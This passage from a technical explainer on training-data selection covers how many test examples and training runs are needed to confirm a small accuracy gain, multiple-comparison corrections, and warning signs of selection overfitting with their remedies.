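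Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found the same problem in real language tasks. They studied methods for training on cheap, unreliable labels with the help of a clean validation set. One method weights each training example to improve the validation result, much as influence-based selection does. On eight data sets, simply training on the clean validation examples beat all the methods in almost every case. On most of the text classification tasks, training on ten clean examples per class was enough to beat one of the best methods, although that method did better when there were fewer than five.

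They then let the methods continue training on the clean examples, but the methods still barely beat a simple baseline that trained on the unreliable labels first and the clean ones second. That two-stage baseline is easy to add to a selection experiment and plays the same role as the weighted mean in the table.

### How many test examples are enough?

Suppose the full-data model is about 60% accurate and selection appears to raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If each model has its own n test examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(2 × 0.24/n). For a gain of 0.015 to reach the 95% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

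n = 0.48 × (1.96/0.015)² ≈ 8,200 test examples per model.

A paired comparison usually needs fewer test examples, because it scores both models on the same examples and takes the difference on each one. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a share q of the examples, the variance of the per-example difference is about q instead of 0.48. Suppose only the subset model is right on 98 of 1,700 test examples, and only the full-data model is right on 72. The gain is 26 examples, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of √170, or about 13 examples. This gain is just significant, with about a fifth as many examples as the unpaired test needs.

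With these sample sizes, however, a true gain of 1.5 points would reach significance only about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of examples needed to detect a true gain with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance, the formula replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the number of examples.

| Comparison | Examples for a 1.5-point gain to be significant | Examples for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.5-point gain |
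|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, per model | 8,200 | 16,700 |
| Paired, exactly one model right on 24% | 4,100 | 8,400 |
| Paired, exactly one model right on 10% | 1,700 | 3,500 |

The 24% row is a reasonable starting point for language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's results, which is about half the unpaired variance. Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the noise further. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

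These calculations assume that the test examples are independent. If several questions are about the same passage, the developer should group the questions by passage when calculating the standard error. On one reading test, Miller found that ignoring the groups gave a standard error about a third of the correct size.

More test examples don't reduce the variation between training runs. When Su and colleagues retrained their language model on identical selections, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.25 points. With k runs per method, the standard error of the difference from this source alone is 4.25 × √(2/k) points, so a 1.5-point gain would be about twice the standard error only with about 62 runs per method. Their 12-point gain over random selection is much easier to establish. Their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test questions, so retraining noise could produce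 a four-point difference even when the interval excludes zero.

Testing several selection methods also raises the chance that a useless one appears to help. With ten useless methods and independent tests at the 95% level, the chance of at least one apparent gain is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction for this. The smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

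### Warning signs and remedies

One sign of selection overfitting is a wider gap between validation and test results for the subset model than for the full-data model. Suppose the full-data model has a loss of 0.50 on the validation set and 0.52 on the test set, while the subset model has 0.45 and 0.53. The full-data model's gap of 0.02 reflects a slightly harder test set, and the additional 0.06 in the subset model's gap of 0.08 comes from selection. During development, developers can check for this by comparing losses on the scoring and choosing parts as the budget grows. The remedy is a smaller budget, fewer candidate settings or more validation examples.

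If the full-data model also has a wide gap, the validation examples may come from the wrong source, in which case the developer needs to collect better ones. Pintelas and Livieris measure the shift between two data sets by comparing the class probabilities a model predicts on each. This doesn't require labels, so a developer can also run the check on recent unlabelled data before selecting anything.

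A selection that changes with the validation sample is another bad sign, and checking for it takes no retraining. The developer splits the validation set in half at random, computes scores from each half, and compares the two sets of examples marked for removal. In the error-free problem, where the 100 validation points average 0.1, about 32% of splits lead to opposite selections, with scores from one half marking the lowest training points for removal and scores from the other marking the highest. In the contaminated problem, scores from both halves almost always mark the same 100 bad points. For real data, the overlap should be far above chance, which is 5% when each half marks 5% of the examples.

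The developer can make the selection more stable by drawing many random resamples of the validation set and removing only the training examples that score as harmful in nearly all of them. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) uses a similar method to choose a model's input features, and repeats it inside each outer fold so that the test fold has no influence on the choice. When a few validation questions dominate the scores, it also helps to rank the training examples separately for each question, as *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* does.

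If removing the selected examples shifts the parameters much more than removing the same number at random, the budget may be too big for first-order scores. The developer can lower the budget, make the sampling rule less steep, or remove the examples in smaller rounds and recompute the scores after each one. If the shift remains large, the developer can retrain with a few of the removed groups put back to find which group is responsible.

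Average accuracy can improve even as accuracy falls in particular classes. The remedy is to limit removals within each class, or to add validation examples from the class that suffered and recompute the scores. Detecting a loss in a small class takes a larger test set than comparing the models overall. In a test set of 1,700 examples, a class that makes up 5% has only 85. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of those, a loss must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant.
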